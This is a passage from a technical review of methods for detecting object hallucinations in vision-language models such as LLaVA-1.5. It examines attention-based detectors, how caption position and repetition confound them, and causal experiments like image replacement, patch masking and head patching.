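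Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to the softmax, in which every new token takes some attention from the others, but this can explain only part of it. In the earlier example of a head that scores all tokens equally, LLaVA's image share fell by only 13% in relative terms between the 10th and the 100th generated token. The measured drops are several times larger, so generated words must receive much more attention per token than image patches do, or the queries must change as the caption proceeds. InstructBLIP also shows the smallest drop despite having only 32 image tokens, whereas token counts alone would predict the steepest drop in models with few image tokens.

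They also compared object words within the same caption. Depending on the model, hallucinated mentions came 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the response than real ones, and their attention to the image was 0.1% to 9.7% lower. The later position alone could produce a difference of this size. If attention to the image fell in a straight line by 60% over a caption, it would be about 8% lower at a word 55% of the way through than at a word 45% of the way through.

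### How pooling can reverse a comparison

Suppose that object words come either early or late in a caption, with the following average attention to the image.

| | Attention when early | Attention when late | Share of words that come early | Average over all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.30 | 0.15 | 80% | 0.27 |
| Hallucinated | 0.32 | 0.17 | 30% | 0.215 |

The last column weights each value by how often it occurs:

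$$0.8 \cdot 0.30 + 0.2 \cdot 0.15 = 0.27 \qquad 0.3 \cdot 0.32 + 0.7 \cdot 0.17 = 0.215$$

Hallucinated words receive more attention than real words both early and late, but their overall average is lower because most of them come late. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. If half the words of each kind came early, the averages would be 0.225 for real words and 0.245 for hallucinated ones.

If every word had the attention shown in the table, a detector that flags words with weak attention would have an AUROC of 56%. Flagging late words instead would raise the AUROC to 75%. A detector that used both position and attention could separate the two kinds of word perfectly by flagging the word with higher attention at each position. So position can make attention look informative when it adds nothing, and it can also hide information that attention contains.

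### Real captions at a fixed position

Zohrabi and colleagues looked for this effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B's detailed descriptions of 5,000 COCO images. They used layers 5–18, where Jiang and colleagues had found their gap, and averaged the attention weights over heads and over the 20 image patches with the most attention. If A is this average, t the position and y the label (1 for real, 0 for hallucinated), the pooled average is

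$$E[A \mid y] = \sum_t p(t \mid y) \, E[A \mid y, t]$$

The pooled average was higher for real objects, as in the earlier work. But at most positions, hallucinated words received as much attention as real ones or more:

$$E[A \mid y=0, t] \ge E[A \mid y=1, t]$$

Only the weights p(t | y), which describe how token positions are distributed for real and hallucinated objects, can explain the difference between the first result and the second. Real objects mostly appear early in the text, where attention to the image is high, and hallucinated objects mostly appear late, where it is low.

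Repetition is a second confounder. Captions often mention a real object more than once but usually mention a hallucinated one only once, and first mentions come with more attention to the image than later ones. Suppose that at a given token position, image attention is 0.20 for first mentions and 0.14 for repeats, whether or not the object is real. If 50% of the real-object words at that position are first mentions, compared with 90% of the hallucinated ones, average attention is 0.17 for real objects and 0.194 for hallucinated ones. The hallucinated average is higher only because more of those words are first mentions.

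Zohrabi and colleagues found that the attention difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared when they compared only first mentions at the same position. Holding position fixed alone removes the advantage of real objects and often reverses it, and holding repetition fixed as well removes most of that reversal. Their data don't support the idea that hallucinated objects generally draw more attention to the image, though the last ten layers may be an exception, because hallucinated first mentions sometimes received more there than real ones. The researchers suggest that attention sinks may play a part when hallucinated words draw strong attention.

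This evidence is a set of average curves without a significance test, and the comparison is least certain early in captions, where hallucinated objects are rare. Still, if the pooled gap had nothing to do with position, it should be large enough to see at a fixed position.

### Does the same hold for SVAR?

Zohrabi and colleagues used only the 20 most attended of LLaVA's 576 patches (3.5%), while SVAR counts attention to all of them, so the two measures can disagree. Suppose the top 20 patches for a real object get 0.040 of a head's attention in total and the other 556 get 0.080. For a hallucinated object at the same position, the top 20 get 0.044 and the rest get 0.046. The hallucinated object then has a higher average over the top 20 (0.0022 compared with 0.0020) but a lower VAR (0.09 compared with 0.12). The reversal could therefore be specific to the most attended patches.

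In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested SVAR, PAS and five other detectors on 5,000 COCO images. They counted only the first mention of each object, which removes repetition as an explanation. Their baseline detector scores each object using only its token's position, counted from the start of the caption.

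| AUROC | Position alone | SVAR | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4% | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9% | 79.3% | 77.1% |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.2% | 76.2% | 74.9% |

On the LLaVA models, counting tokens works better than SVAR and about as well as PAS. Dividing position by caption length improves the baseline by up to 1.4 points but requires the finished caption. SVAR and PAS also rank words similarly to position, which equal AUROCs alone would not prove. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, each had a correlation of at least 0.70 with position. Chen and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on that model's scores. With hallucinated objects as the positive class, its average precision was about 0.51 using position alone and 0.53 with SVAR and PAS added, a difference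 they do not count as an improvement.

In the last three rows, which cover newer models, SVAR beats position by 4 to 5.4 points, and PAS beats it by a smaller margin. If the risk of hallucination rises steadily through the caption, a score that was only a noisy copy of position could not beat position itself, so SVAR must contain some other information on these models. The table doesn't show whether that information concerns the image.

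To find out why the scores change over a caption, Chen and colleagues took objects from the fifth sentence or later and deleted all the sentences before them. This moves the object forward but also removes what those sentences said, so they ran a second version that replaced the sentences with text that suited the task but was unrelated to the image. By comparing the two changes, they attributed about 93% of the drop in SVAR's hallucination score and 98% of the drop in PAS to position. These percentages describe what happens to the scores when a word moves. They don't measure how much of SVAR's success as a detector comes from position, because a score can change a lot with position and still separate real from hallucinated words at each one.

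In the first of two more direct tests of the detectors, Chen and colleagues gave the model a blank gray image together with the caption it had written for the real one. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS ranked the object words almost as well as with the real image. A gray image contains no information about benches or handbags, so the two scores must have depended on something in the text. That could be the length of the caption so far or the words themselves, since some objects are hallucinated more often than others. A few other models were more sensitive to the image.

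The second experiment changed the order in which the model describes objects. The researchers suspect that models mention large, obvious objects first and leave small ones, which are harder to recognise, for later. When they asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest or least obvious things first, hallucinations came much earlier, and SVAR and PAS performed near chance on objects that appeared in the captions from both prompts. The new prompt affected other models to different degrees, so the failure may not be general, but it shows that a high score on ordinary descriptions can depend on the order in which objects are mentioned.

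### Could position work through attention?

One could object that position shouldn't be held fixed at all. Yang and colleagues think that longer text weakens attention to the image and that weaker attention then leads to hallucinations. If position affects hallucination through attention in this way, controlling for position would remove part of a real effect.

But attention also varies between images and captions at the same position. If weak attention leads to hallucinations, first mentions of hallucinated objects should show weaker attention to the image than first mentions of real objects at the same position. Zohrabi and colleagues found hardly any such difference. The reordered descriptions also fit poorly with the idea that longer text causes hallucinations by weakening attention, because the hallucinations moved to the part of the caption where the text is still short. Both results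 concern averages, so they don't rule out an effect in particular attention heads.

### Studies that find a gap and studies that don't

The results on LLaVA-1.5-7B look contradictory until we compare what each team measured. The table counts layers from 0.

| Study | Attention measured | Layers | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | all image tokens | 5–18 | all positions pooled | higher for real objects |
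| Zohrabi and colleagues | top 20 patches | 5–18 | all positions pooled | higher for real objects |
| Zohrabi and colleagues | top 20 patches | 5–18 | same position | equal or higher for hallucinated objects at most positions |
| Zohrabi and colleagues | top 20 patches | 5–18 | same position, first mentions | about equal |
| Wang and colleagues | all image tokens | 19–26 | all positions pooled | no systematic difference |

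The third and fourth rows are consistent with each other, but the last is harder to explain, because Wang and colleagues found no gap even though they did not control for position. Position may have less influence in the layers they chose, 19–26. Zohrabi and colleagues found that attention to the image was fairly stable in the last ten layers, which overlap with these. If attention hardly changes over the caption, late words don't receive less of it, and pooling can't create a gap. Differences in the effect of position between layers would then explain both the pooled gap in layers 5–18 and its absence in layers 19–26. However, Yang and colleagues found that attention to the image declined in nearly all heads of the models they examined, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. But they included every generated token, even punctuation and articles, and counted a head as declining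 even if the drop was small.

The prompt may also matter. Jiang and colleagues asked for a description "in detail", whereas Wang and colleagues asked only "Describe this image." If the plainer request produced shorter captions, their object words were closer together, and position could contribute less to the attention gap. This is also a conjecture, and the prompt is probably not the main reason. SVAR over layers 5–18 still worked as a detector in Wang and colleagues' tests. If the captions in those tests were similar, this suggests that the choice of layers matters more. Measuring both ranges of layers under both prompts would settle the question.

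### A detector that treats position separately

Token position predicts hallucinations well, so a detector should use it. But a network that receives position along with thousands of attention values may rely on position and learn little from the attention values. Zohrabi and colleagues' detector, HaloProbe, uses two networks to avoid this.

The external features, x<sub>e</sub>, are the word's position, how often the caption mentions the object, and whether this is the first mention. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the internal features, x<sub>i</sub>, are 4,096 attention values and three measures of the model's confidence in its choice of word. The attention values are the mean and entropy of each head's attention to its 20 most attended patches, at both the position that predicts the word and the word's own position.

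The first network, f, receives both kinds of features but trains on balanced data. If a certain combination of position and repetition has 95 real words and 5 hallucinated ones, the hallucinated ones are repeated until the numbers match. The external features alone then no longer predict the label, so the network has to learn from the internal ones. Let L<sub>1</sub> be the probability of a word's internal features if the object is real, and L<sub>0</sub> their probability if it is hallucinated, both for the same external features. By Bayes' rule, the network's output estimates

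$$f = \frac{L_1}{L_1 + L_0}$$

It follows that f/(1 − f) equals L<sub>1</sub>/L<sub>0</sub>, the likelihood ratio of the internal features.

The second network, g, trains on the natural data and receives only position and repetition. It estimates the probability that a word is real before anyone looks at the attention, p(y = 1 | x<sub>e</sub>). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. If P is the probability that the word is real given all the features, then

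$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{f}{1-f} \cdot \frac{g}{1-g}$$

and solving for P gives

$$P = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal features indicate a real object, with f = 0.7, but the word comes late and the object appears only once, so g = 0.3. The two kinds of evidence then cancel out, giving P = 0.21/(0.21 + 0.21) = 0.5. If f stays the same but g is 0.9, as might be typical of an early word, P rises to about 0.95.

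### What attention adds to position

An appendix to the HaloProbe paper reports what happens to detection on LLaVA-1.5-7B when random noise replaces some of the features.

| Features that remain | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| All except attention | 84.4% | 82.8% |
| All except position, repetition and first mention | 88.1% | 92.1% |
| Position, repetition and first mention only | 83.9% | 81.7% |
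| None | 84.6% | 50.1% |

Without any internal features, the detector reaches an AUROC of 81.7%, higher than the 74% that Jiang and colleagues measured for SVAR on their own captions. Adding the attention values improves the results a lot, while adding the external features to the internal ones gains only 1.4 points. This doesn't yet show that attention contains information independent of position, because attention declines over the caption and a network can probably infer a word's rough position from 4,096 attention values.

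A better test is to balance the test data too, so that position no longer predicts the label. The AUROC of f alone then falls from 92.3% to 87.7%, so some, but not most, of its success on ordinary captions came from position. This is good evidence that the separate heads contain a signal that is lost when they are averaged. However, the network also receives the model's confidence and the repetition features, so the 87.7% doesn't measure attention alone. Zohrabi and colleagues describe the balancing as based on position, so repetition may still contribute. The network may also be flexible enough to identify the word from the attention at that word's position and learn which objects LLaVA often invents.

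An even harder test used hallucinated words at positions 10–30 and real words at positions 110–130, so that position pointed to the wrong answer. HaloProbe's accuracy averaged 62.3%, compared with 52.7% for a single network trained in the usual way. Separating the two kinds of features clearly helps, but 62.3% is still low when guessing gives 50%. Part of the error comes from g, which still assigns late words a higher risk, as in the usual pattern. Testing f alone on these words would show how much of the error comes from g.

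The ablation in the main paper seems to support the opposite conclusion about which features matter. It measures the share of captions that still contain a hallucinated object after the detector has helped correct them. In one version, the model generates several continuations of up to 20 tokens, and the search keeps the one the detector rates best. In the other, the detector marks suspect objects in a finished caption and GPT-5 removes them. Zohrabi and colleagues applied the second version to captions made of the most likely words and to captions sampled at random.

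| Detector | Search | Editing, most likely words | Editing, sampled words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 25.2% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 19.4% |
| Without per-head attention | 26.4% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 22.0% |
| Without position and repetition | 29.2% | 37.4% | 41.8% | 36.1% |
| Single network on unbalanced data | 25.5% | 28.8% | 23.2% | 25.8% |

The share without any correction is between 51.6% and 53.0%. Removing position and repetition raises the average by 16.7 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing attention. Attention mattered far more for detection.

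The threshold probably explains the difference. Without the external features, g can only learn the overall share of real words, about 0.85. The method then labels a word hallucinated only if f is below 0.15, even late in the caption, where f below 0.5 might otherwise be enough. It still ranks words well (AUROC 92.1%), but it marks fewer of them, so more hallucinations stay in the caption. This measure also doesn't penalise false alarms. A detector that marked every object would reduce the share to zero if the editor followed its marks. The ablation doesn't report how many real objects the captions lost, so it can't show that position is a better signal than attention.

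### A test for SVAR, lookback ratios and PAS

Chen and colleagues recommend that every new detector be compared with position alone. This is a cheap check that would have changed how many earlier results looked. But a detector can fall short of the baseline and still add something to it, so a second test should compare only words in the same circumstances. We can sort object words into groups b with nearly the same position and the same mention number, calculate the AUROC within each group, and average:

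$$AUROC_{within} = \frac{\sum_b R_b H_b \, AUROC_b}{\sum_b R_b H_b}$$

R<sub>b</sub> and H<sub>b</sub> are the numbers of real and hallucinated words in the group, so each group is weighted by the number of pairs it contains. With narrow enough groups, a score that tracks only position gets about 50%. With enough data, the groups could also hold the object word fixed, so "handbag" is compared only with "handbag".

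For the attention gap to survive, SVAR would have to be lower for hallucinated words than for real ones when token position and repetition are the same. Its results suggest that the gap might survive on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, but this looks doubtful on LLaVA-1.5.

Fixing the position removes the effect of length on the lookback ratio, because every word in a group then has the same number of generated tokens before it. For a classifier trained on many heads, the test should use the final output, since the classifier could have learned position from the heads in combination. Chen and colleagues did not include the lookback ratio among their seven detectors.

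PAS would have to be higher for hallucinated words, as Hoang-Xuan and colleagues predict. The same test would help settle their disagreement with Zhong and colleagues, who found that the mean attention per generated word is higher for real objects. At a fixed position, the sum is a constant multiple of the mean, so both rank words the same way. If both teams read the attention in the same layers and at the same token, the difference between real and hallucinated objects could go in only one of the two directions.

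## Does attention weight show how much the image caused the word?

Even if SVAR did separate real from hallucinated objects at a fixed position, which would make it a useful detector, we still wouldn't know whether the model had produced a word with weak attention to the image without the image's help. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues think attention weights can answer this, because attention is the only path by which information passes from one token to another. That is true of the models they study, but it doesn't show that the weight on a path measures how much information passes along it, or how that information affects the word.

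### Weight times vector

A head turns each earlier token j into a value vector v, multiplies it by the attention weight, and adds up the results:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Attention multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, so a large weight on a short vector changes the output very little. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of its weighted vector, ‖A<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>‖. It found that heads in BERT, a text model, often gave large weights to separators and punctuation marks with short vectors, so these tokens contributed little.

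A vector's direction matters as well as its length. In the example below, a head can attend to four tokens. The first coordinate of each vector raises the score of "bench", and the second doesn't affect it.

| Token | Weight | Value vector | Length of weighted vector | Push towards "bench" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.70 | (0.1, 0) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Patch showing the bench | 0.10 | (3, 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
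| Patch showing grass | 0.15 | (0, 4) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Earlier word "park" | 0.05 | (4, 3) | 0.25 | 0.20 |

VAR is 0.25, but the image supplies 53% of the push towards "bench". The word "park" receives 0.05 of the attention but supplies 35% of the push. If the head moved 0.10 of its attention from the start token to the grass, VAR would rise to 0.35 and the push towards "bench" would fall slightly.

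Jiang and colleagues found high attention to the image in layers 5–18 of LLaVA-1.5, but only a weak contribution to the object word. In those layers, attention weight seems to be a poor guide to the direct effect on the word.

The detectors described so far add up or average attention weights without using the value vectors, although Yu and colleagues weight whole heads by their contribution to the output. Including the vectors would add little computation, since the model already produces them.

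### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are the extreme case of large weights on short vectors. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the tokens before the image often receive over 70% of all attention. In LLaVA, these tokens are the start token and the system instruction.

Suppose a head gives 0.70 of its attention to such a sink, 0.20 to the image and 0.10 to the generated words. If the sink's share rises to 0.80 and the others shrink in proportion, VAR falls to 0.13 and the generated words' share falls to 0.07. SVAR would indicate weaker use of the image, and PAS would indicate weaker use of the text, but the image still gets twice as much attention as the generated words. If the sink's vector is close to zero, the head's output keeps its direction and becomes a third shorter.

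Some image tokens are sinks too, so if VAR is 0.30 and 0.25 of that goes to sinks, only 0.05 is left for the rest of the picture. Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* that in most layers of LLaVA-1.5, the image attention of generated words concentrates on the same few tokens. This pattern was much weaker in layer 15, where attention went to the objects being named. On 500 COCO images, they measured the share of an object word's image attention that fell inside the annotated box around the object. It was above 55% in layers 10–25 and highest in layer 15. Part of that comes from the size of the boxes, since a box that fills half the picture would get half of evenly spread attention. Still, attention in the middle layers seems more likely to land on relevant patches than attention in other layers.

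### Visual information that arrives through text

A token can only take information from tokens before it. The instruction and caption come after the image, so any of their words can carry information about it, while the start token, which comes before the image, can't. When the model is about to write "bench", it may attend to the earlier word "park", whose vector already includes information from the trees and paths in the image. VAR counts this as attention to text.

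The image can influence a word as much indirectly, through earlier words that attended to it, as it does directly. If the position that predicts "bench" places 0.10 of its attention on the image and 0.40 on earlier words, and those words placed 0.30 of theirs on the image in an earlier layer, the indirect share is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. This product ignores the value vectors, so it is only a rough estimate of the indirect influence.

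A model can therefore attend strongly to its own words and still rely on the image. This objection only partly applies to PAS, which reads layer 0 by default, where earlier words don't yet carry visual information. But the same position can collect visual information in any later layer, and PAS at layer 0 doesn't measure how much. A position also keeps its vector from layer to layer, so what it took from the image in layer 10 is still available in layer 25, even if its attention has moved to text by then.

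After attention, each layer also applies a feed-forward network to the vector at each position separately. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, used the logit lens to track the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring alternative. At the layer where each model integrated the image most strongly, the feed-forward network accounted for 82% of the change in this gap in LLaVA-1.5, 68% in Qwen2-VL and 48% in PaliGemma, an open model with 3 billion parameters.

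Feed-forward networks work on what attention has brought in, so the image can account for more than the remainder in these figures. But the figures do mean that the same attention can lead to different answers. Mann and colleagues describe a question about whether a dog is wearing a collar, where the right answer is yes. PaliGemma's attention was concentrated on a single region, and support for "yes" grew through layers 0–10. At layer 14, "no" overtook it, and the model gave the wrong answer.

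### The dispute of 2019

Researchers had already debated whether attention explains the predictions of text models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained recurrent networks with an attention layer to classify texts and answer questions. They compared the attention on each word with two other measures of its importance, the gradient of the prediction and the change in the prediction when they left the word out. The correlations were mostly weak.

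They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained model fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction, and for many texts they could construct very different weights that gave nearly the same result. They argued that the highlighted words can't be presented as the reason for a prediction if quite different words could have been highlighted for the same prediction.

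Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a prediction can have more than one adequate explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace chose the alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a model has to use the same parameters to produce its weights for every text.

In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested a model that gave every word equal weight. On some datasets it was about as accurate as the original, so attention wasn't needed there and those datasets couldn't show whether attention explains a model's predictions. They also retrained the model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. Next, they put the original model's learned weights into a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. This network did better with those weights than with equal weights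 or weights it learned itself, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered. Finally, they trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked to some extent, but the resulting weights were mostly less useful to the simpler network.

Both papers studied small networks, so their numbers are little guide to a transformer with 32 layers, but their tests are still relevant. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights can be informative without being the only possible explanation of a prediction, and a detector only needs them to be informative. Showing that weak attention means the model ignored the image would require something like Jain and Wallace's first test, which compares attention with the effect of removing the evidence.

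### Replacing the image

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues come closest to that test. They keep the caption up to the object word and replace the image with each of a fixed set of other images, one sampled for every object category. They then average the model's predictions to estimate what it would have written from the text alone. They compare this average with the prediction for the real image in three ways and treat a small difference as a sign of hallucination.

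The original measure, the difference in entropy, can miss strong reliance on the image. Suppose the text alone gives "fork" 80% and "bench" 20%, and the real image reverses these figures. The prediction has changed, but the entropy is the same, so the difference is zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is 0.83, which does reflect the change. The entropy difference can mislead for a single image because mutual information is an average over many images.

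The third measure uses the raw score Φ that the model gives the object word before the softmax:

$$D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|} \sum_{I \in \mathcal{I}} \Phi(y_k \mid y_{<k}, I, t) - \Phi(y_k \mid y_{<k}, v, t)$$

Here v is the real image, t is the instruction, and 𝓘 is the set of replacement images. D is strongly negative if the real image raised the word's score.

| AUROC | LLaVA-1.5, COCO | MiniGPT-4, COCO | Shikra, COCO | Average, COCO and Pascal VOC |
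|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy difference | 71.7% | 84.0% | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 73.8% | 86.5% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Difference in raw score | 76.6% | 88.1% | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| PAS | 84.2% | 85.6% | 84.5% | 85.0% |

This is good evidence that hallucinated words depend less on the image as a whole than real words do, and it doesn't involve attention weights. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues see the success of both approaches as support for their hypothesis. They suspect that PAS does better because it measures the dependence directly, while the replacement method estimates it from a limited set of images.

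PAS could also do better because it partly tracks a word's position in the caption. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, it worked almost as well when Chen and colleagues' blank gray image replaced the picture. A measure of how much a word relied on the picture should not work that well without it.

Similar averages don't show that PAS and image replacement agree on individual words. If the scores for real and hallucinated objects follow bell curves with equal spread, and each threshold lies halfway between the two means, a detector with an AUROC of 85.0% classifies about 77% of words correctly, and one with 82.2% about 74%. The two could disagree on as few as 3% of words or on almost half. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 37%.

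The main paper compares only the AUROCs. To show that it measures reliance, PAS would have to correlate with D among real objects and among hallucinated objects separately, because two scores that both predict the label will correlate when the groups are pooled. The test would also have to compare words at similar positions in the caption. Late in a caption, the text predicts more of what follows, so real reliance on the image may fall there as well.

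D isn't a perfect standard either. A kitchen caption paired with a giraffe photograph is an unusual input, and the model may react to the conflict itself. A word's raw score can also rise without changing its probability if every other word's score rises by the same amount.

### Removing the patches that get the most attention

Replacing the whole image shows whether the picture mattered, but not whether the attended part of it did. To test that part directly, Wang and colleagues took each object word that LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated, found the patches with the most attention in layers 20–27, covered them in the picture, and had the model write a new description.

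Some hallucinations disappeared when Wang and colleagues covered part of the image, such as a "bowl" where a round area looked like ceramic and a "cell phone" where there was a dark, blurry rectangle. They call this visual uncertainty. Other hallucinations, such as a microwave in a kitchen that had none, persisted, and the model's attention moved to different patches. They attribute these to the context and suggest that the model has learned to attend somewhere before naming an object, even when the attended region has little influence on which object it names. Across 500 images, they attributed about twice as many hallucinations to visual uncertainty as to context.

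If that's right, a model can visibly attend to image patches whether or not they help cause the word. The attended patches helped cause "bowl" but made no difference to "microwave", even though the model's attention to the image was equally visible for both.

The ratio could be too high or too low. Wang and colleagues don't report what happens when they cover random patches. Any small change can lead the model to write a different description, and a word it was barely confident about may drop out for that reason alone, which would make visual uncertainty look more common than it is. A hallucination may also persist because similar patches next to the covered ones still support it, so persistence doesn't prove that the text was responsible.

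Che and colleagues removed image tokens from the language model's input instead of covering parts of the picture. In their main example, LLaVA-1.5 described a fruit stand with bananas, apples and oranges, but the picture showed bananas and kiwis, with no apples or oranges. For each token of the two hallucinated words, they took the five most attended image tokens, 14 image tokens in all, and set their vectors to zero. The new description mentioned the kiwis and no longer mentioned apples or oranges. Further tests narrowed the cause to three tokens, all on a papaya. The logit lens decoded these tokens as "apple" and "orange".

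They repeated the removal on 200 COCO images chosen because they consistently led the model to hallucinate. Setting the top five tokens to zero eliminated 74% of the hallucinated objects and reduced the share of images with a hallucination from 100% to 32%. Every image started with a hallucination, so almost any disturbance could only lower that share. The comparison with real objects is more convincing, because removing the eight most attended tokens eliminated about 80% of hallucinated objects but only about 10% of real ones.

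In *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*, Che and colleagues also compare replacing the tokens with zero vectors to two alternatives, the average of all image tokens and a copy of a neighbouring token. Zero vectors eliminated the most hallucinations. A neighbouring patch may show the same object, so the copy's weaker effect is unsurprising. But the average contains little about any particular patch and also had a weaker effect, so zero vectors may work partly because they are unlike the model's usual inputs.

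Che and colleagues built a detector, EAZY, on this finding. It flags every object that disappears from the second description, and they report accuracy and precision of nearly 80%. Generating that description takes more computation than reading attention weights. If 84% of object words name real objects, and 80% of hallucinated objects and 10% of real ones disappear, about 60% of EAZY's warnings would be correct.

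Mann and colleagues masked far more of the image, the 30% of patches with the most attention (about 173 of LLaVA's 576). Accuracy on questions about the pictures fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary for extracting visual features. But the shape of the attention didn't predict whether an answer was right. On 3,090 questions, the correlations of correctness with attention entropy and with the number of separate attended regions were both indistinguishable from zero.

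The masking result shows that the patches with more attention contained useful information. We can't tell whether they mattered more than the rest, because the paper doesn't report the effect of masking a random 30% of patches, which would also remove evidence. Most answers also stayed the same after the masking, either because the remaining patches were enough or because the question could be answered without the image.

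### Hallucinations that the image causes

Image replacement suggests that hallucinated words depend less on the image than real ones, while EAZY suggests that they depend more on the patches that receive the most attention. Both can be true because the evidence for a real object is usually spread over many patches. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate this.

| Object word | Original image | Eight attended patches removed | Different image |
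|---|---|---|---|
| Large real bench | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Hallucinated apple, from a papaya | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hallucinated microwave, from the text | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Removing eight patches lowers the score for the apple by 0.40 and for the bench by only 0.05. Replacing the whole image lowers the apple's score by the same 0.40 but the bench's by 0.85. So different experiments shouldn't be expected to find the same amount of causal reliance. Che and colleagues note that the few real objects they removed tended to be small or near the edge of the picture, which fits this explanation. A small real object can respond to patch removal as the apple does, so EAZY could mistake it for a hallucination.

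A model that calls a papaya an apple, or a scooter a motorcycle, is relying on the image but misreading it. If Wang and colleagues' ratio is roughly right, about two thirds of LLaVA's hallucinations rely on the image in this way. A detector that flagged only words with no reliance on the image would miss them, even if it measured reliance perfectly. Image replacement can still reach an AUROC of 82.2%, perhaps because a misread papaya supports "apple" less strongly than a clearly visible bench supports "bench".

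A model can also attend to the correct evidence and still be wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about images in which people had marked the region containing the answer. The deeper layers of several model families, including LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma, gave the marked region more attention than the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. In one case a model invented a link between "logitech" and "nano receiver", two terms that probably often occur together in its training text.

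They then used the model's own attention to highlight the relevant region of the picture and asked the question again. They chose the layers that located evidence best on a small set of examples, averaged the attention from those layers, smoothed it into a mask and laid the mask over the image. Accuracy rose across the models they tried. The original attention was already on the right region, but the model evidently hadn't made full use of what was there. The answers to these questions are somewhere in the picture, so the result doesn't show how often the same thing happens with invented objects in captions.

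### Heads with opposite effects

Experiments on patches change the input and therefore every later computation. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind SVAR, instead changed the outputs of particular heads to find out what those heads do. They gave five open models questions that assumed something false about a picture, such as the presence of an absent object, and neutral questions about the same picture for comparison.

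Their method, path patching, starts by running the model on both questions. It then repeats the run with the false assumption but replaces the output of one head with the output from the neutral run. If L is the log-probability of the hallucinated answer minus that of the correct one, the head's importance is

$$I = L_{false} - L_{patched}$$

A positive value means that the head pushed the model towards the hallucination, and a negative value means that it pushed the model away. When the values were averaged over 256 examples, all five models had both kinds of head. The total push towards hallucination was about 1.5 times the total push away from it. The push away was more concentrated. Its five strongest heads provided 27% of it, while the five strongest heads pushing towards hallucination provided 14% of the push in that direction.

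The result also held when the models generated answers normally. Switching off the heads that favoured hallucination lowered the hallucination rate from 44.4% to 22.4% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 28.8% to 22.5% in Qwen2.5-VL. Switching off the heads that resisted hallucination raised the rate, while switching off the same number of random heads had little effect. The random-head control makes this evidence stronger than that from the masking experiments above.

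SVAR adds up the image attention of all heads, so it would count 0.20 in a head that promotes a hallucination the same as in one that resists it. A classifier trained on the separate heads can learn different signs for the two kinds, which may be part of why it does so much better than the sum. But path patching measures the effect of a head's whole output, not of its attention to the image. Answering false questions is also a different task from captioning, and nobody has yet shown that the same heads cause invented objects in captions.

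### Does raising attention prove the point?

If weak attention to the image causes hallucinations, strengthening it should reduce them. Jiang and colleagues tried this by changing the scores from which the softmax computes attention. For each image token i and each head h in the chosen layers, they set

$$s_i^{(h)} \leftarrow s_i^{(h)} + \alpha \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h'=1}^{H} |s_i^{(h')}|$$

where H is the number of heads and α is 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5. The added amount is never negative, so the image as a whole gains attention. Averaging over heads is meant to favour regions that many of them attend to. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO images. F1 here combines the correctness of the objects mentioned with how many of the picture's objects the caption covers.

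| Layers with raised attention | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 15.6% | 76.7% |
| 0–4 | 31.0% | 10.4% | 77.1% |
| 5–18 | 25.0% | 6.7% | 76.1% |
| 19–26 | 53.4% | 14.3% | 77.5% |
| 27–31 | 53.4% | 15.7% | 77.2% |

Applied in layers 5–18, the method more than halved the share of captions with a hallucination. If F1 and CHAIR<sub>i</sub> use the same counts, the model went from mentioning about 70% of the objects in the picture to about 64%. On the same assumption, it mentioned roughly 65% fewer hallucinated objects and 9% fewer correct ones, so most of the objects the method removed were hallucinated.

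The method helped much more in long captions. With a limit of 64 tokens, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> fell only from 23.8% to 18.2%. This fits the idea that late hallucinations occur partly because attention to the image declines over a caption, though the method might also make the model less likely to add further objects at the end.

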